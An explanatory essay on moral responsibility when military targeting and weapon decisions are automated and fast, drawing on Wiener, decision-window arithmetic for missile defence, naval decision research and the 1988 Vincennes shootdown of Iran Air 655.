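# Moral responsibility and foresight when military decisions are made faster than people can think

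## The question and the terms it needs

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned against relying on a machine whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to step in until it has finished. War was one of his examples, and armed forces now use systems that fit his description fairly well. Software sorts sensor data and proposes targets within seconds, and some weapons choose their own targets once a person has switched them on. Moral judgement about the use of force depends on foresight, meaning what a commander or gunner expected an attack to do, or should have expected. Foresight takes time, so people dispute whether anyone still foresees the results of decisions made this quickly, and whether it is fair to hold anyone responsible for them.

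Wiener granted that people might in principle come to understand any machine they built, but the understanding might arrive long after the machine had finished its task. Criticism would then come too late to prevent harm, just as a driver who reacts too slowly has already hit the wall. He didn't think an off switch would solve the problem. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because they send him no signals about the position of his body. Similarly, an operator may have full power to stop a machine but not know when to use it, for lack of timely information about what the machine is doing.

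This problem can also arise over months. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory running at maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months late that he should have stopped production. The problem depends on how fast the machine works relative to how fast news of its effects reaches someone who can act. Wiener thought it likely that learning machines would help decide when to push the button in a war. They would have to learn from war games, since enough real experience to train them would probably have wiped out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing national survival. He advised being quite sure, before starting such a machine, that the purpose put into it is the one we really desire. This advice is for whoever starts the machine, and Wiener did not take up whether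 the person left watching it has an excuse.

### The pessimistic argument

A more pessimistic argument starts from the same mismatch in speed and leads, in four steps, to the conclusion that responsibility is lost.

1. **Responsibility requires anticipating consequences.** People are not to blame for results that they neither foresaw nor should have foreseen. Philosophers call this the epistemic condition. For whether it demands conscious thought, see "Whether a person can be responsible for an act without deliberating".
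2. **Anticipation requires time.** How much time is partly an empirical matter. See "How experienced officers foresee consequences in seconds" and "What experiments show about moral judgement under time pressure", and, for which consequences a hurried person leaves out, "How the time horizon decides which consequences are counted".
3. **Automated timelines remove that time.** See "How much time a military decision leaves for thought", which separates the haste that physics or an enemy imposes from the haste that an organisation imposes on itself. The hardest cases are in "Foreseeing consequences when the other side also reacts at machine speed" and "Approving targets in large numbers: Gaza and Iran".
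4. **So responsibility lapses.** Even if an operator had no time to think, somebody chose earlier to put the operator in that position. For whether that choice carries the responsibility or leaves a gap, see "Responsibility that rests on decisions made earlier". "Ways to put time for judgement back, and their costs" deals with what could stop the lapse.

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz adopts two conditions for responsibility from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza: agents must have a reasonable idea of which outcomes are foreseeable, and they must decide free of duress. She also uses the computer scientist Noel Sharkey's distinction between deliberative reasoning, which people use for weighty decisions, and automatic reasoning, which is quick and handles routine ones.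 When people reason automatically, they set doubt aside, fit fragments of information into a familiar story and overlook missing evidence. Schwarz argues that the faster and more autonomous a system is, the less likely its operator is to reason deliberatively.

Schwarz concludes that such systems limit the capacities that moral agency requires. This is weaker than the claim that responsibility lapses, because someone whose capacities are limited may still be partly responsible. Showing that they bear no responsibility would take a further argument.

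### Deliberation, anticipation and the time horizon

The question depends largely on the difference between deliberation and anticipation, two words that people often use interchangeably. *Deliberation* means consciously weighing reasons for and against an act before doing it. *Anticipation* means forming an expectation, conscious or trained, of what the act will bring about. A gunner who aims ahead of a moving vehicle anticipates where it will be without deliberating, while a planning staff can deliberate for a week and fail to anticipate that a family will move into the target building.

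The claim that anticipation requires time therefore has two readings. If anticipating means working out the consequences by deliberation, it takes a good deal of time, but the epistemic condition becomes very demanding, because nobody would be responsible for anything they had not consciously thought through. If trained expectation counts too, the epistemic condition is easier to accept, but the pessimist needs some evidence that trained expectations are too slow or too unreliable for the decisions at issue. The pessimist can adopt either reading but must use the same one throughout the argument.

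The time at issue is the *decision window*, which runs from the first usable sign of a situation to the last moment when acting or refraining still makes a difference. It is separate from the *time horizon*, which is how far into the future a decision-maker looks when counting consequences. An officer may have ten seconds to decide and care about the next ten years, or have a month to plan and care only about whether the bomb hits. For a strike on a bridge, a horizon of a minute includes the people crossing it, while a horizon of a month also includes patients whose ambulances must take a longer route.

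### From detection to strike

Soldiers call the path from noticing something to attacking it the "kill chain". The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a page from a military reference publisher, lists the usual six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A sensor or a person detects something that may matter (find), establishes what and where it is (fix) and keeps following it (track). Staff then choose a weapon, check the attack against the rules, estimate the harm to bystanders and decide whether to attack (target). The attack follows (engage), and someone then checks its effects (assess). To prevent harm, people must foresee it by the end of the targeting step. Assessment comes too late for those already hit, although it can inform the next strike.

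The six steps belong to what militaries call dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up during the day's operations. Deliberate targeting is much slower. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, planners prepare deliberate targets 72 to 96 hours ahead, and their products may include estimates of collateral damage. Once the joint force commander has approved the planned missions, authority to engage passes down to the operators who carry them out. Anything that appears after the day's order has gone out falls to dynamic targeting. There, the Air Force warns, staff caught up in the daily rhythm can slide into "blind target servicing", with little or no anticipation of what the enemy will do. Nothing in that warning depends on AI; busy people can lose sight of consequences without it. (The Air Force has since updated the publication, according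 to its *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026).)

Software now speeds up several of these steps at once. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who oversaw the American campaign against Iran in 2026, said AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days. He also said that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites an earlier US Army demonstration in which 20 people using a system called Maven did targeting work that had needed 2,000 people in 2003. Both examples describe the process as a whole, so we can't tell from them how long a person spent on any single decision. A force can use the hours it saves to judge each target more carefully or to attack more targets.

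### Systems that recommend and weapons that select

Maven is a *decision-support system*, software that recommends targets or actions that a person then accepts or rejects. An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The Pentagon uses the same definition and counts a weapon as autonomous even if a person supervising it can override it, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

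A semi-autonomous weapon falls between the two. It may steer itself, but it attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* shows how hard it can be to sort real weapons into these categories. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy radar emitters on its own since the early 1990s, so it was arguably autonomous all along. The same machine can also be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on what its owner lets it do. The Altius drones of the American company Anduril can run a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each attack.

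The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) applies only to weapon systems, so software that only proposes targets seems to fall outside it, however closely people follow its proposals. In 2026 a House subcommittee proposed separate guidelines for systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The White House also ordered the Pentagon that year to update the 2023 directive within 90 days.

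### Where the person stands

Engineers say that a person who approves each attack before it happens is "in the loop". Someone "on the loop" supervises the system, which goes ahead unless that person vetoes the attack. A commander can also set limits beforehand, such as an area, a period and a class of targets, and let the weapon operate within them. One operation may have people in all three positions.

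These people have time to think at different points. Whoever approves attacks has to think between the recommendation and the shot. A supervisor has only the interval between the machine's choice and the point of no return, and must first notice that something is wrong, like Wiener's ataxic patient. The commander who sets limits may have days, but has to foresee a kind of situation without seeing the particular one in which the weapon will fire. A 2026 commentary from RUSI, a defence think tank in London, treats the question of where human judgement "sits in time" as increasingly central to command.

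American policy does not require any one of these positions. The Department of Defense requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no formal definition, and Just Security notes that American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level varies with the circumstances. The rules also set limits in advance by requiring a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that match its commander's and operator's intentions, or else break off or request more input from the operator. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against time-critical or saturation attacks by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. The supervisors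 of these systems are likely to have very little time to use a veto.

### Kinds of responsibility

Suppose that targeting software flags a truck as a rocket launcher. A lieutenant has twenty seconds to decide, sees nothing on her screen that contradicts the label, and approves the strike. The truck was carrying irrigation pipes, and two farmers die. The software mislabeled the truck because an analyst had skipped a required check on its data months before. A colonel had set the twenty-second limit because he wanted more strikes per day.

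*Causal responsibility* for the deaths means having contributed to them. The lieutenant's approval, the analyst's omission, the colonel's order and the software all contributed, but that doesn't settle who is to blame. The standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, is a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused it, but their ignorance may clear them of blame.

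The lieutenant may be in the same position. Someone is *blameworthy* if it would be fitting to blame them for acting wrongly. If she had no reason to doubt the label and no chance to check it, she may not be blameworthy. The analyst may well be blameworthy, though he was nowhere near the strike. The pessimistic argument is mainly about blameworthiness, because whether blame is fair depends so much on what people could foresee.

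A person is *answerable* for an act if others may properly ask them for their reasons and expect a justification. An inquiry can ask the lieutenant why she approved the strike, and ask the colonel why she had only twenty seconds to decide. She may have a good answer even if he does not. Time pressure could therefore remove someone's blame and still leave them answerable.

*Legal liability* depends on what the law in force forbids and whom it requires to pay compensation. It can differ from blame. The analyst may deserve blame without having committed a crime, and the state may owe the farmers' families compensation even if nobody in its service was at fault. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that responsibility for the lawful use of AI tools rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. This shows where the department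 means to place legal responsibility, but not whether an operator with twenty seconds to decide deserves blame. Even the legal standard can be unclear. According to a 2026 article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, published Australian doctrine does not specify what standard applies to a commander who has less than 90 seconds and a recommendation written by AI.

Finally, *felt responsibility* is how responsible a person reports feeling. The lieutenant may lie awake for years over a strike she was not to blame for, while the analyst never hears of it and sleeps well. The philosopher Günther Anders, whom Schwarz discusses in *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, predicted in the 1950s that people would let computers take over responsibility for decisions and stand aside, relieved and triumphant. Even if he was right about the relief, the people who felt it might be as blameworthy as before.

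## How much time a military decision leaves for thought

Nobody gets a whole decision window to think in. Sensors have to pick something up, the data has to reach the person deciding, someone has to check it, and carrying out the order takes time as well. We can treat the window as a budget:

*time for judgement = decision window − sensing − transmission − verification − execution*

Verification means checking that the information is right, for example that a dot on a screen is a missile and not a flock of birds. Judgement means deciding what to do about it, based on the probable consequences of an attack. Automation usually shortens sensing and transmission, but it can lengthen verification.

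### A worked case: a missile coming over the horizon

Some anti-ship missiles, called sea-skimmers, fly a few metres above the water so that the curve of the Earth hides them. A radar mounted 20 metres up first detects a missile flying at 4 metres when it is about 27 km away. The missile arrives 90 seconds later if it flies at 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, and 27 seconds later if it flies at 1,000 metres per second.

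The crew can't use all of that time. Suppose they must stop the missile at least 2 km from the ship, because debris from a closer interception could still damage it. In one example in *Missile Defense Problem*, Boord and Hoffman use 10 seconds for the system reaction time, which is the delay between detecting a missile and being able to launch against it. Suppose also that checking the contact takes 5 seconds and the interceptor needs 3 seconds to fly 2 km.

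| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From first sight to impact | 90 s | 27 s |
| Decision window (until the missile is 2 km away) | 83 s | 25 s |
| Sensing, transmission and launch preparation | −10 s | −10 s |
| Verification | −5 s | −5 s |
| Interceptor's flight | −3 s | −3 s |
| **Left for judgement** | **65 s** | **7 s** |

The faster missile travels a little over three times as fast as the slower one, but it leaves only about a ninth of the time for judgement, because the other steps take just as long. If the crew also keep 10 seconds in reserve for a second shot, they have 55 seconds for judgement against the slower missile and none against the faster one.

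Seven seconds is plenty of time to react to a signal but too little to read a 60-word report. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015), 1,469 adults pressed a button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after correcting for equipment delays, and they spent about 131 milliseconds of that detecting the image. In the experiment reported in *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*, adults read silently at about 252 words per minute. At that pace, a 60-word report takes 14 seconds to read. In 7 seconds an officer could read about 29 words, with no time left to weigh them.

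Figures for how long a person takes to weigh a report are harder to find. In *Integrated Ship Defense*, the engineers Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001) put typical manual decision times aboard ship at 15 seconds. This is a working figure from people who designed such systems, not an experimental result. Even if it includes reading the report, it fits easily into 65 seconds but not into 7. Their own example is harsher than the one above, because the ship detects a supersonic missile at about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km), 20 seconds before impact. They concluded that a person could not approve each shot in such a case.

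The designers' solution was to have officers decide beforehand. The officers assign rules to sectors around the ship, such as a minimum speed for targets, how many missiles the system may fire and whether it may fire without approval. The software scores how likely each radar track is to be real, raises the score as more detections come in, and fires once the track passes a threshold and meets the other criteria. Officers who expect an attack can choose a "Sensitive" setting, which makes the system fire sooner but makes a mistake somewhat more likely. The designers wanted mistaken automatic missile launches to be a hundred times rarer than mistaken recommendations to fire. They acknowledged that automation carried some chance of a false engagement, with little or no time for anyone to intervene.

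### Three things that "faster than humans" can mean

People often say that machines now fight "faster than humans", but this covers three quite different situations.

Some events happen too fast for people to react in time. A rocket fired at a tank from 50 metres away, travelling at 250 metres per second, arrives in a fifth of a second. The crew would only just be pressing a button when it hit. Only a device that the crew had switched on before the rocket was fired could stop it, and any judgement about bystanders must also have been made before then.

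Other events, such as the 1,000 m/s missile, are *too fast to deliberate* about, although people can see them and respond. An officer with 7 seconds can notice that the contact is climbing like an airliner and hold fire, but can't consciously compare the reasons for and against firing. Whether the officer foresees anything depends on how good their trained expectations are.

Finally, a decision may be hurried even though the situation leaves enough time to think. Suppose an analyst must approve or reject a proposed strike on a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow, but her unit allows 20 seconds per target, enough time to read about 84 words. Nothing about the warehouse requires this limit, and a supervisor could change it to 20 minutes.

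According to the pessimistic argument, automated timelines remove the time people need for anticipation. In the rocket case, this is true for anyone acting in the moment. In the missile case, there is too little time for deliberation, but not obviously too little for anticipation. In the warehouse case, there was time, but somebody decided not to give it to the analyst.

### Inherent and induced time scarcity

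*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) makes a similar distinction, based on the cause of the time shortage. *Inherent time scarcity* is a short decision window that physics or the enemy imposes. The paper's example is nuclear early warning, where missiles usually take less than 30 minutes to arrive. *Induced time scarcity* is a short window that an organisation imposes on its own people. The example here is the pressure that Israeli officers reportedly felt to approve targets in Gaza as fast as software proposed them (see "Approving targets in large numbers: Gaza and Iran").

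A shortage of time is induced if people would have longer to decide once the organisation dropped its own deadlines and quotas. By this test the analyst's shortage is induced and the ship's is inherent. The length of time available isn't enough to tell the two apart, because leaders facing a nuclear warning may have many times longer than the analyst with her warehouse, yet their shortage is inherent.

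But many real cases are mixed. A captain can't slow down a missile, but an admiral may have chosen to send the ship close to a hostile coast, where the enemy could fire from short range. Even the nuclear deadline depends partly on policy. Leaders have to decide before the missiles land only if they plan to launch before then, perhaps because they fear losing their weapons. A country that trusts its submarines to survive an attack can wait to see whether the warning was real. In such cases the scarcity of time is inherent for the person deciding, but someone else's earlier choice made it worse.

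### Whether AI buys time in nuclear early warning

One proposal for relieving inherent scarcity is to let AI process the data from early-warning sensors. If software recognises a launch sooner, leaders have more of the 30 minutes left in which to decide. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that this would work, because people would have to spend extra time checking what the software told them. Their objection amounts to a simple subtraction:

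*net gain = time saved − extra time to verify*

Suppose analysts need 5 minutes to interpret the sensor data and AI does it in 1, saving 4 minutes. If checking the AI's result takes 3 minutes longer than checking the analysts' work did, leaders gain 1 minute. If it takes 6 minutes longer, they lose 2. Only the extra checking time counts, since a careful government would also check a warning from human analysts.

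Amoroso and colleagues give three reasons to expect a lot of extra checking. One is that we can't tell from high accuracy in tests whether the system is right on a particular occasion. This matters a great deal when real attacks are very rare. If a system raised a false alarm once in ten years and a real attack came once in a thousand years, about 99% of its alarms would be false. Leaders therefore couldn't skip verification just because the system had a good record.

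Their second reason comes from research on adversarial examples, inputs that researchers design to fool machine-learning systems. These have exposed mistakes that a person would never make, and nobody can currently rule out similar mistakes in early-warning systems. The more obvious the mistakes are to people, the weaker this reason seems. If an officer could see at once that the original image showed sunlight on clouds, the check would take seconds. But much sensor data doesn't form a picture that anyone can judge at a glance.

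The remaining reason is that leaders may want to know what a warning is based on before deciding whether to believe it, and the inner workings of a neural network are hard to explain even without a deadline. Amoroso and colleagues did not measure any of these delays, so they have shown only that verification could use up the time gained.

The extra time to think would be a real gain if verification were quick and did not depend on the AI. For example, a ground radar might confirm a launch detected by an infrared satellite, with no need for anyone to understand how the software had read the satellite data. It would also help if the checks ran alongside something that had to happen anyway, such as getting the leaders onto a secure line. An early alert could then be useful even if nobody acted on it until the ordinary process had confirmed it, because the leaders would already be assembled.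 Saving 4 minutes by leaving out the checks would not be a real gain, because leaders might spend the extra time thinking about an attack that was not happening.

### Why armed forces want speed

Much of the military case for speed goes back to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot. Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018) is a set of briefing slides from 1987, which the Air Force's university press published after his death. Boyd described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting (making sense of what one has observed), deciding and acting, now known as the OODA loop. A pilot who goes through the cycle faster than his opponent keeps changing the situation, so the opponent keeps reacting to one that no longer exists. Boyd's advice was to "compress own time and stretch-out adversary time", taking away the enemy's foresight until the enemy became confused and began to overreact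 and underreact.

This doesn't imply that the faster side always wins, which an article from INFORMS (2010), a professional society for operations research, calls an oversimplification of Boyd. *Speed versus Quickness*, published on Slightly East of New, the website of Boyd's associate Chet Richards, describes a side that goes through its loops more slowly but keeps the initiative because it understands what its opponent is thinking. Richards considers orientation, or making sense of the situation, by far the most important part of the loop. On this reading, a force that speeds up its attacks by spending less time on orientation has not followed Boyd's advice.

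AI has revived the idea that deciding faster helps a force win. Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, argues that military advantage is moving from firepower to the tempo of decisions. When a force needs minutes rather than hours to find and attack a target, the target has less chance to move or hide. Watson adds that speed "must be governed", since it leaves less room to correct mistakes in a crisis. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point predicts that commanders who once had time to think will have to decide in seconds. Its two authors work for Scale AI, which has an interest in that prediction. In their more modest closing example, software helps to rebuild a battalion after a battle in one hour instead of eight by handling the personnel, medical and supply records, while the commander still takes time to choose the new leaders.

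The phrase "speed wins" comes from a memo that the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued on 9 January 2026. In it, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth was mainly writing about how fast the department adopts AI, rather than how fast it makes decisions in combat. He wanted it to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release and to track "cycle time and adoption rates". He used the phrase in the same sense in a speech at SpaceX praising the department's AI office, according to the Department of War's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

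Fast adoption can still affect how much time people have in combat. One of the memo's projects is to develop AI agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", and Hegseth asked for monthly figures on operational cycle times as well as on deployment. He also listed testing and certification rules among the possible "blockers" to remove, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If a unit gets a new, less-tested model every few months, its operators have less chance to learn where the model tends to go wrong, and would need to check more during the operation itself, when time is shortest. The memo contains no estimate of how much time this extra checking would take.

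### The moral case for speed

The best moral argument for speed is that waiting is also a choice, and people may die because of it. In ship defence, the effect of delay can be calculated. If each shot has probability *p* of stopping a missile, and the shots succeed or fail independently, the chance that the missile gets through *M* shots is (1 − *p*)^*M*. With *p* = 0.8, it is 20% after one shot, 4% after two and 0.8% after three. Prengaman and colleagues thought a ship would typically need three. An officer who loses one of those three shots by hesitating makes a hit five times as likely.

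Waiting can still be right. Suppose a hit would kill 50 sailors, so losing the third shot adds about 1.6 deaths on average (3.2% of 50). If another check lowers the chance of shooting down an airliner carrying 150 people by 2 percentage points, it saves 3 lives on average. If it lowers the chance by only 1 point, it saves 1.5 lives, which roughly equals the deaths added by waiting. This calculation gives sailors' and passengers' lives equal weight, though many people would say that sailors should accept more risk than civilians. An officer can't settle the matter by appealing to caution, because both options put people in danger.

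The argument for deciding quickly is weaker when the harm is further off. A rocket launcher that drives away may fire on a town next week, or an air strike may destroy it tomorrow, or it may never fire again. The expected harm from waiting is then the harm the launcher would do, multiplied by the chance that it escapes and does it. For a warehouse, which cannot move, waiting ten more minutes usually adds almost no expected harm.

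A commander might argue that hitting more targets per day saves lives overall by ending the war sooner. That could be true of the campaign as a whole, but it needs evidence that the extra strikes do shorten the war. It also wouldn't justify giving people less time to judge each target. If reviewing targets is what limits the number of strikes, the commander could assign more reviewers and give each of them more time.

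## How experienced officers foresee consequences in seconds

An officer with seven seconds to judge a fast missile can't weigh the reasons for and against firing, but may still have a trained expectation of what will happen. Whether the pessimistic argument succeeds depends partly on what that expectation includes and where it comes from.

### Recognition and mental simulation

The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders and found that they seldom listed their options, rated each one and picked the best, which is how decision theorists traditionally described a good decision. In *Decision Making in Action*, Klein (1993) described *recognition-primed decisions*, in which people recognise from experience what kind of situation they face, and this brings a suitable action to mind. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) applies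 the model to air defence at sea, where an officer's radar might pick up an aircraft flying towards her ship at 8,000 feet.

1. She notices *cues*, such as its altitude, speed and course, and whether it answers the radio.
2. The cues fit a *familiar pattern*, perhaps a patrol plane that likes to come close and then turn away. The match tells her what the pilot probably wants, what to watch and what should happen next.
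3. A *typical action* comes to mind, such as a warning on the military distress frequency.
4. If she has doubts, she runs a brief *mental simulation* of the action. She realises that a civilian pilot would be talking to air traffic control and might not hear her.
5. She *acts or adjusts*, in this case by repeating the warning on a civilian frequency. If no adjustment would help, she turns to the next most typical action.

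When a situation looks familiar enough, experienced officers do the obvious thing without first imagining how it will play out. They still have some foresight, because the pattern they recognize includes an expectation of how, for example, an aircraft will behave. If the aircraft doesn't turn away when it should, the officer has a reason to doubt that she has read the situation correctly. But she has not considered afresh what her own action will cause.

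Fast chess suggests that people can still simulate consequences when time is short, even though simulation takes conscious effort. In a game with three minutes per player, a player who makes 40 moves has an average of 4.5 seconds for each, yet strong players who broadcast such games often explain aloud what they are threatening and which reply they expect. Some of this talk may rationalize a move that came to them without thought, but a player who names the opponent's reply before it comes has foreseen it. The philosopher Barbara Montero argues in *Thought in Action* (2016) that experts generally keep thinking while they perform.

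Some evidence points the other way. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus reported in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that the international master Julio Kaplan more than held his own at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read out to him. This shows that one player could play well without much conscious thought, but not that players normally do. Extra thinking time also seems to help. The psychologists Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst found in 2003 that grandmasters made more and bigger mistakes in rapid games than at the normal pace.

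### What the Aegis studies counted

The best-known figures on how naval officers make decisions come from a 1993 study by Kaempf, Wolf and Miller. The researchers studied command-level officers on Aegis cruisers, warships whose radar and computers can track hundreds of objects at once, and identified 183 decisions in 14 incidents. Of these, 103 were judgements about what was happening and 80 were choices about what to do.

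Two Navy papers from 1996 summarise the results slightly differently. One is by Hutchins and colleagues, and the other is *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, by Morrison, Kelly and colleagues.

| | Hutchins and colleagues | Morrison and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judged the situation by matching its features to experience | 87% | 87% |
| Judged it by building a story to explain the facts | 13% | 12% |
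| Chose an action by recognition | 95% | 94% |
| Chose it in another way | 5% | 6% |

The differences in the figures are tiny. Ninety of 103 judgements is 87%, and the other 13 are 13%. For 80 decisions, 95% and 94% differ by a single decision. The papers' different descriptions of the last two rows matter more. Hutchins and colleagues say that officers recognised a suitable action in 95% of cases and compared several options in the rest. Morrison and colleagues say that in 94% of cases officers recognised which known tactic applied under the *rules of engagement*, the orders governing when a force may fire. In the rest, they worked something out from past experience. Under the second description, much more of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the rules.

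The figures reflect how analysts classified the decisions afterwards and don't measure whether the officers were right. Klein also co-wrote the fuller 1996 account, so the coding was not a sceptical test of his model. Still, it is encouraging that officers often use a quick decision to make the next one easier. Only 20 of the 80 actions were meant to settle the matter, while the others were meant to get more information (14), manage resources (22) or reach a better position (24).

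The Navy studied such decisions more closely after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Hutchins and colleagues describe an experiment in which six pairs of experienced officers each went through four simulated scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 aircraft or ships of interest in each. On average, they took only half the actions the rules of engagement required. Twice, a team fired at an aircraft without first completing the required identification or warnings. The researchers deliberately made the scenarios crowded and ambiguous, so we shouldn't expect the same error rate on an ordinary watch.

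Many of the mistakes were failures of memory or attention. Officers forgot whether they had warned an aircraft, or mixed up two track numbers. Morrison and colleagues add that some misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and some kept their first assessment of a threat despite what they learned later. When eight expert teams tried a set of aids, including a new display that graphed each aircraft's recent history, they identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. The scenarios lasted no longer than before, so part of the problem had been how much the officers had to remember.

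### Foresight written into the rules

If officers mostly pick a known tactic, much of the foresight in their decisions comes from people who had weeks to think. This can work well. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) quotes the orders for American ships in the Persian Gulf that year. They included a series of warnings: radio calls, then locking on with fire-control radar, then flares, lights and warning shots, with the instruction "Do not stop after just one step." Whoever wrote them had foreseen that a harmless pilot might miss the first warning, so a captain who followed the orders didn't need to think of it himself.

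But some of the warnings were poor ways to tell an airliner from a fighter. Airliners don't normally carry equipment that detects a radar lock, so their pilots would not react to one. The Navy briefed arriving crews that neither Iranians nor commercial aircraft would answer on the military distress frequency, so silence there did not help distinguish between them. Another order required ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". An officer who relies on such rules benefits from their authors' foresight but may also repeat their mistakes, with little time to notice them.

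### When a trained expectation deserves trust

Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for research on how intuition goes wrong, to establish when an expert's intuition is reliable. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two requirements. The environment must be regular enough for the cues to predict what happens, and the expert must have had a real chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. An expert's confidence doesn't show that an intuition is reliable, since people can be just as confident when neither requirement is met.

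Chess meets both requirements, and so do parts of air defence. Missiles obey physics, and crews can practise interceptions until they know what a closing missile looks like. Deciding whether a silent aircraft is hostile is different, because crews can't deduce a pilot's intentions from the aircraft's speed and height, and an enemy may imitate an airliner.

Officers also get poor feedback on these decisions. A captain who holds fire and sees the aircraft turn away may never learn whether it was dangerous, and one who shoots it down can't find out what it would have done. Wars and near-wars are too rare for most officers to learn much from their own mistakes. The Vincennes had never been in combat before the day she shot down the airliner, though some of her crew had.

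The crew's training had taught them to tell enemy aircraft from friendly ones, but not from airliners. In a large exercise off the Philippines that May, they had to pick out attacking aircraft among other traffic, but they relied mainly on a coded signal that identifies friendly military aircraft. They may even have learned the wrong lesson in the Gulf, where American ships challenged 150 aircraft in the month before the shootdown. Of these, 125 were Iranian military and only two were commercial. The investigators recommended that missile drills include some target drones flying like airliners.

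### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. The routine flight to Dubai was leaving 27 minutes late. The ship's computers recorded its sensor data, so investigators could compare that data with what the crew had said and done. Times are in UTC and distances in nautical miles.

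| Time | Recorded distance and altitude | On board the Vincennes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 06:47 | 47 miles, 900 ft | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft | An operator reports a transponder code used by Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft | The ship reports an F-14 and plans to fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
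| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 ft | The captain, Will Rogers, holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 ft | Soon afterwards, he hears that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | about 12 miles, 12,400 ft | He turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 ft | The first missile hits |

All 290 people on board died. The airliner had climbed throughout its flight, stayed inside its assigned air corridor and transmitted only its own transponder code.

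Rogers had known of a possible threat for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, judged that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, as the aircraft approached 10 miles, the distance inside which the ship's missiles became less likely to stop an attacker. Rogers spent much of the time dealing with the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim another that books and equipment fell off the desks.

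The F-14 code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator had selected the airliner as it took off, but the device that read transponders kept reading signals from the airport until someone changed its setting by hand, which he didn't do for almost 90 seconds. The airliner kept the F-14 label even though the code appeared only once.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The investigators took the idea of "scenario fulfillment" from a Navy medical team. It holds that people who expect an attack unconsciously distort data to fit that expectation. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) shows that this explanation is uncertain. According to Rogers, the same medical team found it highly implausible that five or more people at separate consoles had all misread their displays in the same way. Roberts also describes a rival theory from the master's thesis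 of Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force captain. Two ships had given the airliner different track numbers, and the system dropped one of them, 4474. Dotterway argued that this number was then given to an American jet that really was descending, so the crew read the jet's figures correctly but took them for the airliner's.

The investigators ruled out a mix-up of track numbers on the data link between ships. But they recorded that, about two minutes before the firing, an operator briefly called up track 4474, which by then referred to a friendly aircraft some 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, when its actual speed was about 380. This fits Dotterway's theory well, though it doesn't prove that the descent reports came from the same mistake.

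### What haste explains and what it does not

Haste explains much of what went wrong. With a few more minutes, someone would probably have noticed that two track numbers were in use, or asked why the F-14 code had not come back. But one important check would have taken only seconds. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats had the aircraft's altitude on his console, and Crist wrote that a quick look would have shown the aircraft was climbing. The officer said he had no reason to doubt the people reporting to him. The ship's large screens couldn't show altitude, and to see a trend on his own console, he had to remember one number and compare it with the next.

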